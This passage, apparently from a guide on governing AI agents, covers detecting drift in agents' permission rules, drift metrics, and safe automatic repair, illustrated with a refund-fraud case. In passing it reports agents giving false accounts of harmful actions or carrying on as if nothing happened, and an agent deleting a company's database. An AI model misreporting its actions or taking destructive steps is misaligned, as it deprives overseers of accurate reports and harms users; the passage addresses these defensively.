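The company should take the list of refunds from the payment system instead of asking the agents what they did. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of the harmful cases where its reaction was known, and gave a false account in another 11%. Staff can also search several months of payments for large refunds without a recorded approval, which might reveal earlier gaps nobody noticed.

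Restoring a rule doesn't reverse everything an agent did while the rule was weakened. The agent may have saved a new permission, changed a file that other agents read, or sent a customer's data elsewhere, so reviewers need to look at what agents changed as well as what they paid. After a model update, reviewers can rerun a sample of past requests on the old model to find decisions that would have been different.

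### Measures of drift

Three measures show whether detection is improving.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the first agent losing the rule until a person learns of it | 9.5 hours in the refund case |
| Share of agents matching approved policy | Agents that report the right policy, divided by all agents that should exist | 931 of 1,000, or 93.1% |
| Age of open exceptions | Days since each temporary loosening began | Median 3 days, oldest 400 days |

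Hourly planted tests would cut the average detection time to about 30 minutes, during which two refunds would go out. Average detection time can mislead because it includes only the faults that somebody found. If a thorough audit finds a rule that has been missing for a year, the average gets much worse even though detection has improved. The company should therefore report how each fault was found and how long that took.

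In the second row, suppose 950 of the 1,000 agents sent a report and 931 of those matched. Dividing by 950 would give 98%, but that ignores the 50 agents the company knows least about. The company should also separately count the agents whose rules are looser than approved, because one agent that can delete a database is more worrying than 19 with an outdated spending report.

For active exceptions, the age of the oldest matters more than the median age. If nine exceptions are three days old and one is 400 days old, the median is three days, but everyone has probably forgotten the old one. Any exception still active after its end time should trigger an alert, because its automatic expiry has failed.

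### When automatic repair does harm

Software can automatically restore the approved rules as soon as it finds a difference. Similarly, Anthropic notes that device-management tools can reinstall Claude Code's managed settings on a schedule, in case a developer with administrator rights has edited them.

Automatic repair can undo a deliberate change. Suppose fraudsters start collecting refunds of $150 at 3 a.m., and the manager on duty makes the agents hold every refund for approval. At 3:10, the repair software detects that the rules don't match the approved version and restores the $200 limit. The fraud resumes, and the manager may believe that the emergency rule is still in force. The software could also cancel a legitimate break-glass exception and block the work that the exception was meant to allow.

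An emergency change should update the approved record as well as the live rule, because a change made only to the file on a machine will be lost at the next scheduled reinstall. The release system can add a temporary version to the record with an end time, and the repair software will enforce that version until it expires. A temporary version that loosens a rule needs the same approvals as any other emergency loosening. Otherwise, an attacker could add a harmful change to the record and the repair software would keep it in place.

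The repair software should also treat looser and stricter rules differently:

| Difference from the approved record | Response |
|---|---|
| Looser, with no valid exception | Save a copy, restore the approved rules and alert a person |
| Looser, under a valid exception | Leave it, and check again when the exception ends |
| Stricter | Alert a person, who decides |
| Looser for some actions and stricter for others | Apply the stricter rule to each action and alert a person |

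With these responses, the software never loosens a rule by itself, so it would have left the manager's 3 a.m. change in place. It can still interrupt legitimate work if someone forgot to record an exception, but that person will soon report the problem.

How much automatic repair helps depends on how fast an agent can do damage. If a person takes 20 minutes to respond, the support company pays one or two large refunds without approval, so it could reasonably leave the repair to the manager on duty. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, which is too fast for a person or most repair software to stop. For actions like that, the company needs a limit that the agent's own settings can't remove.

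If the software has to restore the same rule repeatedly, such as three times in an hour, another program or a person is probably changing it back. The software should then stop the affected actions and alert someone, because the correct rule is briefly not in force before each repair. It should also repair a few agents first and check the result, since a mistake in the approved record would otherwise reach every agent at once.
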